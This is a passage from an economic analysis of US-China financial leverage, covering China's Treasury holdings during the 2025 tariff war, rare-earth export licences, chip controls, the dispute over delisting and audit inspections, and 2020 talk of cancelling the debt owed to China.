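| Belgium | 394.7 | 402.1 | 411.0 | 415.5 |
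| Japan | 1,125.9 | 1,130.8 | 1,134.5 | 1,135.0 |
| United Kingdom | 750.3 | 779.3 | 807.7 | 809.4 |
| Canada | 406.1 | 426.2 | 368.4 | 430.1 |
| Cayman Islands | 417.8 | 455.3 | 448.3 | 443.0 |
| All foreign holders | 8,898.1 | 9,049.6 | 9,013.4 | 9,047.5 |

Mainland China's Treasury holdings fell by $18.9 billion in March, before Trump announced the tariffs that upset the market, then by $8.2 billion in April and less than $1 billion in May. Ma noted in *China cuts US Treasury holdings for third month amid trade war* that the May figure was China's lowest since March 2009, though the decline was gradual.

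China holds some of its Treasuries through custodians elsewhere. Holdings in Belgium rose by $8.9 billion in April, while holdings in Hong Kong fell by $15.8 billion. If sales ordered by Beijing caused all of the declines in mainland China and Hong Kong, those sales totaled $24 billion. Ahmed and Rebucci's estimate of the effect of foreign sales, the largest of the estimates, implies that sales of that size would explain only about 0.2 points of the half-point rise in the ten-year yield. The smaller estimates imply that they would explain almost none of it.

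Canadian holdings fell by nearly $58 billion, seven times as much as mainland China's. The drop was probably routine, though some commentators took it for retaliation by Canada, which was also a target of the tariffs. The Treasury's later figures show Canadian holdings falling again in July, October, January and the following April, the months in which Canadian banks close their financial quarters, and recovering each time.

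Transaction data also suggest that governments did not drive the selling. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury International Capital Data for April* (2025), private foreign investors sold a net $46.8 billion of Treasury notes and bonds that month, while foreign official institutions bought a net $6 billion. These data have the same gaps as in 2015, and the Treasury has since lowered its figure for China's holdings in May 2025 by almost $24 billion, to $732.7 billion (*Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities*). That revision is larger than the April and May declines it first reported, so it remains possible that China sold a modest amount in the spring.

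Some foreign investors were selling Treasuries. BNY, a bank that holds securities for investors worldwide, recorded foreign sales on eight of eleven trading days after April 4, according to Funds Society's *Foreign investors sold nearly 41 billion in Treasury bonds*. But foreign buyers soon returned. Chavez-Dreyfuss (2025), in *Foreign holdings of US Treasuries rise in May despite China drop*, reported net foreign purchases of $146 billion in May, when Washington and Beijing agreed to cut their tariffs.

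The other suspects were hedge funds, which can hold many Treasuries with little money of their own. In the basis trade, which Fortune (2025) described during the turmoil, a fund buys a Treasury bond and sells a futures contract on the same kind of bond at a slightly higher price. The two prices converge as the contract nears its end, and the fund keeps the difference. Because the difference is tiny, the fund borrows most of the purchase price, often in the repo market, where the bond serves as security for a short-term loan.

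Another popular trade in early 2025 was a bet on swap spreads. A fund bought Treasuries and entered into an interest-rate swap in which it paid a fixed rate and received a floating one. It would profit if Treasury yields fell relative to the swap rate. Many funds expected this because they thought the administration would relax bank rules and banks would then buy more Treasuries. When Treasury prices fell instead, the funds lost money and their lenders wanted more collateral. Funds that could not supply it had to sell Treasuries, which pushed prices down further. Hedge funds owed $2.5 trillion in the repo market at the end of 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Tariff fears trigger hedge fund unwind and yield spike* (2025). If they had cut that by 2%, they could have sold more Treasuries than all private foreign investors did in April.

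Analysts disagreed about which trade had failed. Hedgeweek, citing Bloomberg, blamed the basis trade. The DESK's *China's US$759bn Treasury holdings hang by a thread as tariff war escalates* (2025) reported that outstanding five-year note futures fell by 280,000 contracts between April 8 and 9. That drop, worth $28 billion at $100,000 a contract, is consistent with funds closing basis trades. But BNY's *A Trio of Treasury Market Issues* found no evidence that the basis trade had reversed. It pointed instead to the ten-year swap spread, which fell by nearly 0.15 points between April 2 and 8. The blogger mensmercatus wrote in *What didn't happen in the bond market* that repo rates hardly moved that week, although a forced exit from the basis trade should have moved them.

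The fall in swap spreads doesn't show who was selling, because sales of Treasuries by foreign investors would also have caused it. Jonathan Cohn, a strategist at Nomura quoted by Barbuscia and Chavez-Dreyfuss, took it as a sign of "heavy foreign real money selling," meaning sales by investors who had not borrowed to buy, such as pension funds and central banks. He thought hedge funds had then made the fall worse. The best account of the episode seems to be that private foreign investors sold some Treasuries after a policy shock, and leveraged funds had to sell more. China may have been among the sellers, but the figures make it unlikely that it was an important one.

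### What made Washington pause

Early in the afternoon of April 9, Trump suspended the higher tariffs on most countries for 90 days, leaving a 10% tariff in place. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people had been getting "a little queasy." The timing and his own words make the bond market a likely reason for the retreat, though share prices had also fallen by about 12% in four trading days and he was hearing from worried business leaders.

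The pause gave relief to almost every country other than China, but in the same announcement Trump raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125%. China was the one large creditor that had retaliated. If Trump had feared that Beijing would sell its US bonds, or believed that it was already selling them, China was the country he had most reason to placate.

Beijing also could not use the sell-off as leverage. A threat works only if the party making it can promise to stop once its demands are met. No government could offer to bring yields down in exchange for lower tariffs, because thousands of private investors were selling for their own reasons.

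Japan, the largest foreign holder of Treasuries, came closer to a threat than China did. On May 2, 2025, during Japan's tariff talks with the United States, Finance Minister Katsunobu Kato said on television that Japan's Treasury holdings were a "card" it could play. Two days later, he said Japan was not thinking of selling them.

### Licenses for rare earths

China used a different instrument, export controls. On April 4, the day it announced its matching tariff, its Commerce Ministry began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earth elements and of magnets that contain them. Rare earths are a family of metals that manufacturers use in small quantities. Dysprosium and terbium, for example, let magnets keep their strength at high temperatures, so car motors, wind turbines and guided missiles need them. China does about 60% of the world's rare earth mining and 91% of the refining,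 according to *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

The licensing rule allows exports with the ministry's approval. An exporter applies, names the foreign customer and explains what the material is for, and the ministry has 45 working days to decide. A slow decision can do nearly as much harm as a refusal. In May, China's magnet exports to the world were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped making one of its cars in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets, and some suppliers in Europe also shut production lines.

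The two governments met in Geneva on May 10 and 11 and agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, the American one from 145% to 30% and the Chinese one from 125% to 10%. American officials soon complained that China was still issuing the licenses slowly. Washington restricted exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese chemical plants use. After talks in London in June, China sped up some licenses and the United States lifted those restrictions.

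The two countries escalated again in the autumn of 2025, this time faster. At the end of September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On October 9 China added five more rare earths to its control list and claimed the right to license some goods made abroad with even traces of Chinese material. It also put controls on certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and restrictions on critical software and Boeing parts.

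Three weeks later, on October 30, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. The United States cut the fentanyl tariff to 10% and suspended its new blacklist rule. China suspended the October controls but kept the April licensing system. It also promised to resume buying soybeans and to crack down on the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

It is hard to tell how much of this the licenses achieved. In May, the 145% tariff was cutting off goods that American retailers sell, and importers were warning of empty shelves, which would have pushed Washington to negotiate even without a shortage of magnets. October is better evidence of the controls' effect, because the American tariff had been steady at 30% for five months and the new pressure came from China. China gave up the controls it had just imposed and received something in return. The Straits Times' *China's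 Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) concludes that the export controls "helped pressure Washington to back down," which seems about right.

### Why licenses worked faster than bonds

The Federal Reserve can replace a Chinese buyer of Treasuries within a day by creating money, but the dysprosium that China supplies for magnets takes much longer to replace. A new refinery takes years to build, and manufacturers who design a motor around one kind of magnet cannot easily switch to another. Carmakers had only a few weeks' stock of magnets when Chinese export licensing slowed.

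Restricting rare-earth exports also cost China far less than selling its Treasuries might have, and it left the country's savings untouched. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024. Even counting magnets and the customers that Chinese producers lost elsewhere, the cost was tiny compared with the roughly $150 billion that China might lose if it sold its Treasuries and the dollar fell by 10%.

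The ministry can also adjust the pressure by approving one company's license and delaying another's, or by issuing a batch of licenses just before a summit. A government that has sold its bonds cannot threaten to sell them again until it buys them back, at whatever the market price is by then. The state controls sales of its reserves too, but their effect depends on what other investors and the Federal Reserve do next, whereas a factory without magnets stops regardless of how investors react. The ministry also learns from license applications which foreign companies depend on which materials.

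China's rare-earth export licenses become less effective with each use, because buyers who have lost their supply once will pay for another source. Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths after China restricted shipments in 2010. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. But such projects will take years, and China needed the pressure to work within months.

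### Chip controls

The United States has a similar hold over advanced chips. American companies design the best AI processors and make much of the software that chip designers need, and nearly all chipmaking machines use American technology. Since October 2022 Washington has used this position to deny China the most advanced processors and the equipment to make its own. When the Biden administration tightened the rules in December 2024, China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials are used in chips and military equipment.

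Chip controls share several advantages with rare-earth licenses. A government department runs them and can loosen them overnight, China has few good substitutes for the chips, and the controls don't put national savings at risk. But they cost American companies money. When Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 processor to China in April 2025, Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion, and the industry lobbied hard to regain the market.

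US chip controls also work more slowly than China's magnet controls, because a shortage of processors holds back China's AI companies over years, whereas a shortage of magnets stops an assembly line in a month. China can also get around some of the chip controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by The Straits Times, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centers abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips.

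In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets. For years American officials had insisted that the export controls were a matter of national security and not negotiable. If Lutnick's account is right, China won an exception through its control of the magnet supply.

By the end of 2025, each government could therefore cut off something the other needed, and each had seen the other do it. This mutual threat is closer to a balance of terror than Treasury holdings had ever been. In the condition for when a stake restrains its holder, p is high because a government that breaks the truce can expect retaliation almost at once, and W is low because that government cannot avoid the loss in the short run. W will grow as the United States opens refineries and China improves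 its own chips, so the restraint should weaken.

### What the holdings did in 2025

China's bond holdings arguably restrained Beijing even in the 2025 trade war. The second week of April was the best opportunity in many years for a hostile sale. The market was already falling, hedge funds were being forced to sell, and another $50 billion of sales within a few days might have caused a panic. China had just matched a 125% tariff, so it was not trying to avoid a fight, yet its recorded holdings hardly changed. This is stronger evidence of restraint than anything in 2018, because China could have done more harm.

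It is still unclear whether China held back from punitive sales of US debt to protect its savings. The renminbi had fallen to its weakest level against the dollar since 2007, which again gave China grounds to keep its dollars, and the Federal Reserve could have made a sale pointless by intervening. Most importantly, China was already using a better means of retaliation. Its largest recorded monthly reduction of the year, $25.7 billion, came in July, two months into the tariff truce (Xu 2025, *China Slashes US Debt Holdings to 16-Year Low in July*). If fear of losses had been limiting sales that China wanted to make as punishment, one would expect its sales to cluster around the tariff escalation.

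Another argument is that China's Treasury holdings restrained Washington without China having to sell them. Trump gave way to pressure from the Treasury market, foreigners own close to a third of that market, and investors' fear that China might sell may have led them to sell sooner. This is possible, though nobody can measure the effect. But the tariff relief went to countries other than China, and Washington cut its tariffs on Chinese goods only a month later, after yields had steadied and factories had begun to run short of magnets.

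It seems most likely that the bond market restrained Washington in April 2025 and that China's bond holdings made no visible difference to either government. Summers had worried about a few governments with political motives, but the investors who forced Washington's retreat were mostly private and wanted only to avoid losing money.

### The truce in 2026

The truce survived a Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 that removed part of the American side of the bargain. The Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, including the fentanyl tariff on China. He replaced them with a temporary 10% duty on imports from all countries, and in July with a 12.5% tariff on goods from 60 trading partners, including China, over forced labor.

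Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they announced a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and China agreed to buy Boeing jets and farm goods. In September, as Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would be extended from November 10 to January 10, 2027. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he said that China was on course to buy the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but was falling short on other farm products. The two sides also agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, from toys to corn, but have not yet published the final product lists or set a date, according to Financial Express' *US, China agree to lower tariffs on $60 billion in goods*.

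The third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, produced friendly statements but few commitments. On the same day, an American rule took effect that further restricted China's access to advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that the rule covered data centers in third countries, one of the main gaps in the controls. China called the rule a breach of what the leaders had agreed, but five days later it extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony. The suspension now runs to January 27, 2027, while the general licensing rules stay in force, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington tightened chip restrictions further.

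Rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said in the report that China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step. By holding back part of the supply, China keeps its leverage while the truce formally holds.

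In the last week of November, Washington announced a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Martin reported in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* that the tariff is in line with the rate the two governments had agreed on but could double if the talks collapse. On November 30 several American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, and China announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where officials hope to extend the truce once more. AsiaOne's list of what the two sides still want from each other includes farm purchases, rare earths, chips, Taiwan and two detained Americans, but not China's Treasuries.

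## Chinese companies on American stock exchanges and the delisting dispute

The American government owns almost no Chinese bonds, but private American investors own many Chinese shares, and some of China's best-known companies raised their first large sums abroad in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to end trading in Chinese shares on American exchanges unless China let American inspectors read the files of Chinese auditors. Chinese officials had refused for more than a decade but agreed in 2022.

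### What Americans own

At the end of 2025 Americans held $318 billion of securities from mainland China, $300 billion of it in shares, and another $119 billion from Hong Kong, according to preliminary figures from the U.S. Treasury (2026). Together these made up 2.3% of the foreign securities Americans owned. The figures understate American investment in Chinese companies because the Treasury assigns each security to the country where its issuer is legally resident, and many Chinese companies issue their shares from the Cayman Islands. Much of Americans' Chinese stock therefore appears under other countries, according to the U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Portfolio Holdings of Foreign Securities as of December 31, 2024* (2025). Americans held $3,073 billion of Cayman securities at the end of 2025, but that total also includes investment funds and companies from elsewhere.

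In April 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that American institutions held about $830 billion of Chinese shares on the mainland, Hong Kong and US markets (Fortune, 2025). That was slightly more than the $757 billion of Treasuries recorded for mainland China in the same month. But one Chinese agency manages China's reserves and can sell them on the leadership's orders, whereas the shares belong to thousands of American funds and individuals. Washington can forbid them to own the shares, but they would then have to sell, probably at a loss.

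About $250 billion of the $830 billion was in American depositary receipts. An American bank issues these certificates against a foreign company's ordinary shares, which it holds, and they trade in New York in dollars. If the company is cross-listed, meaning its shares also trade on a second exchange such as Hong Kong's, an investor can usually exchange the receipts for shares there.

Most Chinese companies listed in New York are small, and a few very large ones such as Alibaba account for much of the market value. The counts below come from the 2020, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025 editions of *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges*, a list that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission compiles for Congress.

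| Date | Chinese companies listed | Total market value |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 217 | $2.2 trillion |
| May 2021 | 248 | $2.1 trillion |
| June 2022 | 261 | $1.4 trillion |
| September 2022 | 262 | $776 billion |
| Early 2023 | 252 | $1.03 trillion |
| January 2024 | 265 | $848 billion |
| March 2025 | 286 | $1.1 trillion |

These are the values of whole companies, and often only a small part of a company's shares trades in New York.

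### A claim without ownership

Chinese law limits or bars foreign ownership in industries such as internet services and the media, so companies in those industries raise foreign money indirectly. The founders personally own the company that holds the Chinese licenses, and they set up a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, to sell shares to foreigners. A Chinese subsidiary of the holding company then signs contracts with the licensed company and its founders. The licensed company typically agrees to pay its profits to the subsidiary as fees for services. The founders pledge their shares to the subsidiary, give it their voting rights, and grant it an option to buy them out if the law ever allows it.

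An American who buys the stock therefore owns part of a Cayman company whose claim on the licensed company is a set of contracts. Accountants call the licensed company a variable interest entity (VIE). According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capital Markets and China* (2024), about two-thirds of the Chinese companies listed in the United States use this structure, which has no definitive legal standing in China.

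The contracts can leave foreign investors with little protection. In 2010 Alibaba moved its payment business, Alipay, into a separate structure that excluded Yahoo, which owned 43% of Alibaba. When the Chinese government later halted a $34.5 billion share offering by Alipay's successor, Ant, foreigners had invested an estimated $10 billion in Ant's offshore parent and reportedly had no legal right to get it back.

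Beijing could therefore inflict large losses on American shareholders by enforcing its existing limits on foreign ownership. It has tolerated the structure because its technology companies needed the money, and because a ruling against one company's contracts would scare investors away from the others. Dooley and his co-authors described China's Treasuries as collateral for foreign investment in China. The holder of a Cayman share has no claim on those Treasuries and would depend on Washington deciding to retaliate.

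### The dispute over auditors' files

After accounting frauds at Enron and other American companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. Its inspectors interview an auditor's staff and read its working papers, which record the evidence behind its opinion on a company's accounts. Chinese officials kept the inspectors out, often citing national security. Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) describes a stand-off of more than ten years, during which American exchanges continued to accept Chinese listings.

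Washington stopped tolerating the stand-off over audit inspections in 2020, after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, turned out to have inflated its sales. That December, President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to identify every listed company whose auditor the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not fully inspect. If this lasted three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the company's shares, including trading outside the exchanges.

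Congress passed the Act with support from both parties despite the large American investment in Chinese shares. At first, the Act did not stop Chinese companies from raising money in the United States. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that they raised $17.5 billion in American share offerings in the year to spring 2021, more than four times the previous year's total. The prospect of delisting in three years probably did not deter companies that wanted money immediately.

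The ride-hailing company DiDi went public in New York in the summer of 2021, and Chinese regulators opened a data security review days later. By December DiDi was preparing to leave the exchange. Beijing had shown that it would let a Chinese company and its American shareholders take large losses over a security concern, so American negotiators could reasonably have expected it to do the same in the dispute over audit papers.

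On December 16, 2021, the PCAOB formally determined that it could not inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong, and in March 2022 the SEC began to name companies that used those auditors. By May it had provisionally or finally named over 120, according to EqualOcean, a business information service. China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records* reported that the SEC had named 173 companies by December 13, including Alibaba, Baidu and the oil company Sinopec. With 2021 counted as the first year without inspections, the SEC would have had to ban trading in the companies' shares in early 2024.

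Chinese shares fell so steeply in March 2022 that Goldman's model of market prices implied a 95% risk of delisting, according to Fortune (2022). In mid-March, officials at a meeting chaired by Vice Premier Liu He promised continued support for overseas listings and reported progress in the talks. In April, China's securities regulator proposed dropping a 2009 rule that required Chinese officials to lead any on-site inspection.

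### The state companies leave

Chinese officials worried most about the audit files of state-owned companies. The commission's list for October 2020 included 13 companies owned by the central government, and by May 2021 eight were left. The companies that left included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, but their removal was unrelated to the audit dispute. The New York Stock Exchange delisted them because the Trump administration had barred Americans from investing in companies it linked to the Chinese military.

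On August 12, 2022, two weeks before the two governments signed an agreement on inspections, five state companies announced that they would voluntarily delist from New York: PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life, the aluminum producer Chalco and a Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai. They cited low trading volumes in New York and the cost of meeting American rules. Both reasons were plausible, since their main listings were in Shanghai and Hong Kong, but the announcements came on the same day, which suggests that someone above the companies made the decision. The Congressional Research Service reported that every company managed by China's central government had left by January 2023.

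The commission attributed most of the fall in listed value between June and September 2022 to these departures, although the prices of other Chinese shares also dropped sharply that quarter. American investors in the departing companies lost little because they could sell before the shares stopped trading or exchange their receipts for shares in Hong Kong.

Inspectors could not review the future audits of the companies that left the American exchanges, which made it easier for Beijing to give the inspectors access to the files of the companies that stayed.

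### The inspection agreement

The PCAOB signed the agreement, called a Statement of Protocol, with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on August 26, 2022. It allowed the board to choose any firm and any audit, see complete working papers, and question the auditors. Erica Williams, who chaired the board, stressed that the agreement granted this access "on paper."

Investors were cautious too. A few days after the signing, Goldman estimated that Chinese shares listed in the United States would rise 11% if the threat of delisting disappeared and fall 13% if delisting went ahead. If Goldman was right about both outcomes, investors still saw about a 46% chance of delisting, the probability at which the expected gain and loss balance.

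The PCAOB then tested it by carrying out inspections in Hong Kong from September to November, according to the National Law Review's *PCAOB'S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). Another National Law Review article reports that the board sent 30 people for nine weeks. They inspected KPMG's affiliate in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong, and picked the audits of eight companies that were state-owned or in sensitive industries, where Chinese officials had the most reason to withhold something. They found numerous deficiencies in the auditors' work, which is some evidence that they saw genuine files.

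On December 15 the board announced that it had secured complete access for the first time and withdrew its finding from the previous year, which reset the three-year countdown to delisting. The PCAOB (2022) credited the Act and wrote that access to American capital markets "is a privilege and not a right." Two weeks later Congress shortened the limit from three years to two. The board reassesses its access every year, so the countdown restarts if China blocks access again.

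### Who held whom hostage

Both sides would have lost money from a mass delisting. A 13% fall would have cost the listed companies' shareholders about $100 billion at September 2022 prices. Goldman later estimated that Americans held $250 billion of depositary receipts, on which the same fall would have cost them about $33 billion. That is less than 0.1% of the value of the American stock market, which may be why so few members of Congress objected.

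Delisting would have deprived Chinese companies of easy access to the world's largest pool of investors. Startups depended on that access most, because venture capital funds invest in young companies expecting to sell their shares later, and for Chinese technology companies that usually meant selling in New York. Hong Kong offered a partial substitute, and Alibaba, JD.com and Baidu had listed there by 2022. But its market has fewer buyers and sellers, and many smaller companies did not meet its listing requirements.

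In the condition for when a stake restrains its holder, G was what Beijing gained by keeping the files closed, L was China's loss if its companies had to leave New York, and W was the part of that loss that Hong Kong could save. W was substantial, so L − W was probably well below $100 billion, especially since foreigners would have borne much of the loss. But two things favored a concession. The Act left the SEC no discretion, so p, the chance that refusal would bring the loss, was close to one. The departure of the state companies also reduced G, because the remaining files mattered less to Beijing.

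The Act was an attempt at compellence, but it avoided most of the problems that had made Chinese talk of dumping Treasuries ineffective. Congress demanded the files of certain accounting firms, and inspectors could tell within weeks whether they were getting them. Chinese officials knew the deadline and knew that no American official could quietly let it pass, whereas the people who had threatened to sell Treasuries had no authority to do so. Compliance would also end the threat, because the law itself restarted the countdown.

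It also helped that China could give way without much embarrassment, because the two sides signed as regulators and the inspections took place in Hong Kong rather than Beijing. A demand that China stop subsidizing its industries or change its policy on Taiwan would have been harder for it to accept, even with the same deadline and penalty.

Beijing had other reasons to settle. In 2022 China's economy was weak, its technology companies had lost much of their value, and Liu He was trying to calm investors. In a stronger year, Chinese officials might have let the deadline pass and told companies to move to Hong Kong. The PCAOB is also not a neutral judge of what its inspectors achieved. Still, the threat of delisting was very probably the main reason Chinese officials granted full access. More than ten years of requests without a penalty had failed to secure it, while officials granted it less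 than two years after the Act became law.

### Delisting as a threat in 2025

In February 2025 Trump accused China in a memo of using American capital to modernize its military. He told officials to check whether Chinese companies were meeting American audit standards and to examine the offshore structures they use to list. On April 9, the day he raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125%, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was asked on Fox Business Network about removing Chinese companies from American exchanges. "I think everything's on the table," he replied, according to Axios' *Bessent doesn't rule out delisting Chinese stocks* (2025). Bessent added that Trump would decide and said he was confident the two presidents would resolve the dispute.

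A few weeks later, several Republican members of Congress, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, to express "grave concern" about Chinese companies on American exchanges. They named Alibaba, JD.com, and the self-driving car company Pony.ai, among others.

Goldman estimated that American investors might have to sell about $800 billion of Chinese shares, nearly everything they held, in an extreme case where Washington forbade them to own Chinese shares anywhere. A delisting alone would not force sales on that scale. American institutions that might be unable to trade in Hong Kong hold only about 7% of Chinese depositary receipts by market value, according to the bank's estimate in Bloomberg's *China Stocks Face Risk of $800 Billion US Outflows, Goldman Says*.

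Investors did not seem to expect delisting. Between the tariff announcement of April 2 and early May, an index of Chinese companies listed in New York fell by about 7%, and an index of technology companies in Hong Kong fell by 4.6%. The two indexes contain different companies, so fear of delisting explains only part of the 2.4-point gap. Chagee, a Chinese tea chain, raised $411 million on Nasdaq on April 17, during the worst weeks of the tariff war.

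No general delisting followed, and China made no visible concession. Washington had not told Beijing what would end the threat. China was already providing access to the audit files, the only demand backed by a legal penalty, so the administration would have needed a new rule or finding to expel any company. The threat had also weakened since 2022. Alibaba had upgraded its Hong Kong listing in 2024 so that mainland investors could buy its shares through a link between the exchanges. Goldman counted 27 more companies that would probably qualify for a Hong Kong listing, including PDD, the owner of the shopping app Temu.

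Fund managers had moved too. Cameron Chui of JPMorgan Private Bank told reporters that American holdings of Chinese shares were well below their level of five years earlier, though he did not think Hong Kong's market could match New York's. But an analyst at BNP Paribas noted that American investors were adding modestly to their Chinese and Hong Kong shares at the end of 2025 (Cheesley, 2026, *US Investment In Chinese Equities Climbs*).

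### New limits from both governments in 2026

Only two mainland companies went public in the United States in the first half of 2026, and together they raised $59.5 million. Wu (2026) reports in *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street* that more than 50 others were waiting for Beijing's permission to do so. Hong Hao, an investment manager in Hong Kong, told Wu that companies still see a New York listing as highly prestigious.

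Part of the decline came from an American campaign against stock fraud. Promoters talked up the shares of tiny companies, many of them Asian, on social media and then sold their own shares at the peak. Nasdaq responded with stricter rules, including a higher minimum amount that companies based in China and Hong Kong must raise. According to The Business Times' *IPOs of tiny foreign firms nearly vanish in US after pump-and-dump crackdown* (2026), Nasdaq found that 143 of 151 recent Chinese listings would have failed the new test. These companies were so small that their absence hardly changes what either country has at stake.

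Moolenaar also kept up the pressure on larger companies. In June the Pentagon added 65 names to its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. In July he and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to consider restricting the listed companies' access to American investors, according to Ripon Advance's *SEC must restrict access to U.S. capital markets by Chinese military companies* (2026). At a minimum, they wanted exchanges to add a warning flag to the ticker symbols of companies under American sanctions.

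The greater change came from Beijing. Since March 2023 Chinese companies with offshore parents have needed approval from China's securities regulator to list abroad. *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (Li 2026) reports that by June 2026 closer scrutiny was pushing companies to unwind these structures. In November the regulator told law firms that it would not approve overseas listings by companies that had set up an offshore parent after the 2023 rules took effect, unless they first moved their legal home to China (*Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*, The Straits Times, first reported by Reuters). The regulator had approved only six Hong Kong listings by offshore-registered companies so far in 2026. Reuters put the 2025 figure at 50, though a Chinese law firm's count suggests about half as many.

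Beijing wants more control over technology, data and the money companies raise abroad, and is not simply steering companies away from the United States, since the rule applies to Hong Kong as well as New York. It has also slowed approvals for makers of AI, chips and humanoid robots. Hong Kong can probably absorb the loss, since its new listings raised HK$404 billion (about $52 billion) in the first ten months of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

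Chinese startups, including the AI company StepFun, have begun moving their legal home to China. Foreigners who buy their shares in Hong Kong will own part of the Chinese company itself, which is a firmer legal claim than a share in a Cayman Islands shell company. Beijing will also find the investment easier to supervise. American threats to bar Chinese companies from New York's exchanges will matter little to a company that never listed there.

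## The threat to China's holdings and its retreat from Treasuries since 2020

Chinese economists, editors and officers have talked about selling Treasuries to hurt the United States. The United States could do more harm to China, because it controls the records of who owns the bonds. A Treasury bond is an entry in an electronic ledger at the Federal Reserve, which shows how much of each bond the large banks and dealers hold. Those banks keep their own ledgers for their customers. A foreign central bank may be one of those customers or have an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. If it uses a custodian in Brussels or Hong Kong, that custodian relies on an account in the United States.

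Washington could freeze the entries. China would still own the bonds but could not sell them or collect the money due. A president can order a freeze by declaring an emergency under a 1977 law, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against tariffs under that law did not affect the law's powers over foreign assets. Washington could also cancel the debt. That would be a default, and creditors could challenge it in court under the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects the validity of the public debt.

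Dooley and his co-authors relied on the US power to freeze or seize China's reserves when they called those reserves collateral. Because of this power, China could lose nearly its whole stake, rather than only some of its value. In *China's "Fake" De-Dollarization*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Setser estimates that China's reserves still include about $1.8 trillion in dollars.

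### Talk of cancelling the debt in 2020

In April 2020, as the coronavirus shut down much of the American economy, Senator Lindsey Graham demanded that China pay for the damage. Graham, a sponsor of the 2007 currency bill, told Fox News that the United States should start "canceling some debt that we owe to China," according to The Dispatch. Senator Marsha Blackburn suggested withholding only the interest.

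On April 30 the *Washington Post* reported that some administration officials had also discussed cancelling part of the debt. The story, reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. officials crafting retaliatory actions against China over handling of coronavirus pandemic* (2020), relied on two unnamed people and left unclear whether President Trump supported the idea. His economic adviser Larry Kudlow called the report "absolutely and unequivocally untrue," according to a Reuters story carried by WHBL. Trump told reporters that cancellation was "a rough game," according to Udayavani's *Trump indicates tariff on China for COVID-19 damages* (2020). He said that stopping interest payments could undermine the "sanctity of the dollar" and that he could raise $1 trillion from tariffs instead.

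Kudlow denied that the administration was considering cancellation, but the *Post* had reported only that some officials had discussed it, so both accounts may be true. Trump's answer is more useful evidence, because he rejected the idea on the grounds that it would harm the United States.

That harm could easily have exceeded the gain. Washington then owed China nearly $1.1 trillion, and at an interest rate of 2%, cancelling all of it would have saved about $22 billion a year. The government owed other lenders roughly $18 trillion, so if fear had led them to demand 0.12 percentage points more, the extra interest would eventually have offset the saving. Eswar Prasad, who once ran the International Monetary Fund's China desk, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that a selective default would damage the safe-haven status of all Treasuries by setting a precedent for refusing to repay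 any of the debt. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin told The Dispatch to expect "a collapse of the global financial system" if Washington made Treasuries hard to trade.

*The Philadelphia Inquirer* added that Chinese officials were unlikely to wait while American politicians debated cancelling the debt, and could sell first or stop exporting critical materials. Yeung reported in the *South China Morning Post* that analysts thought cancellation highly unlikely but expected the talk alone to make Beijing consider cutting its holdings. If it did, it moved slowly, since China's recorded Treasuries stayed above $1 trillion for almost two more years.

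### What China concluded from the freeze of Russia's reserves

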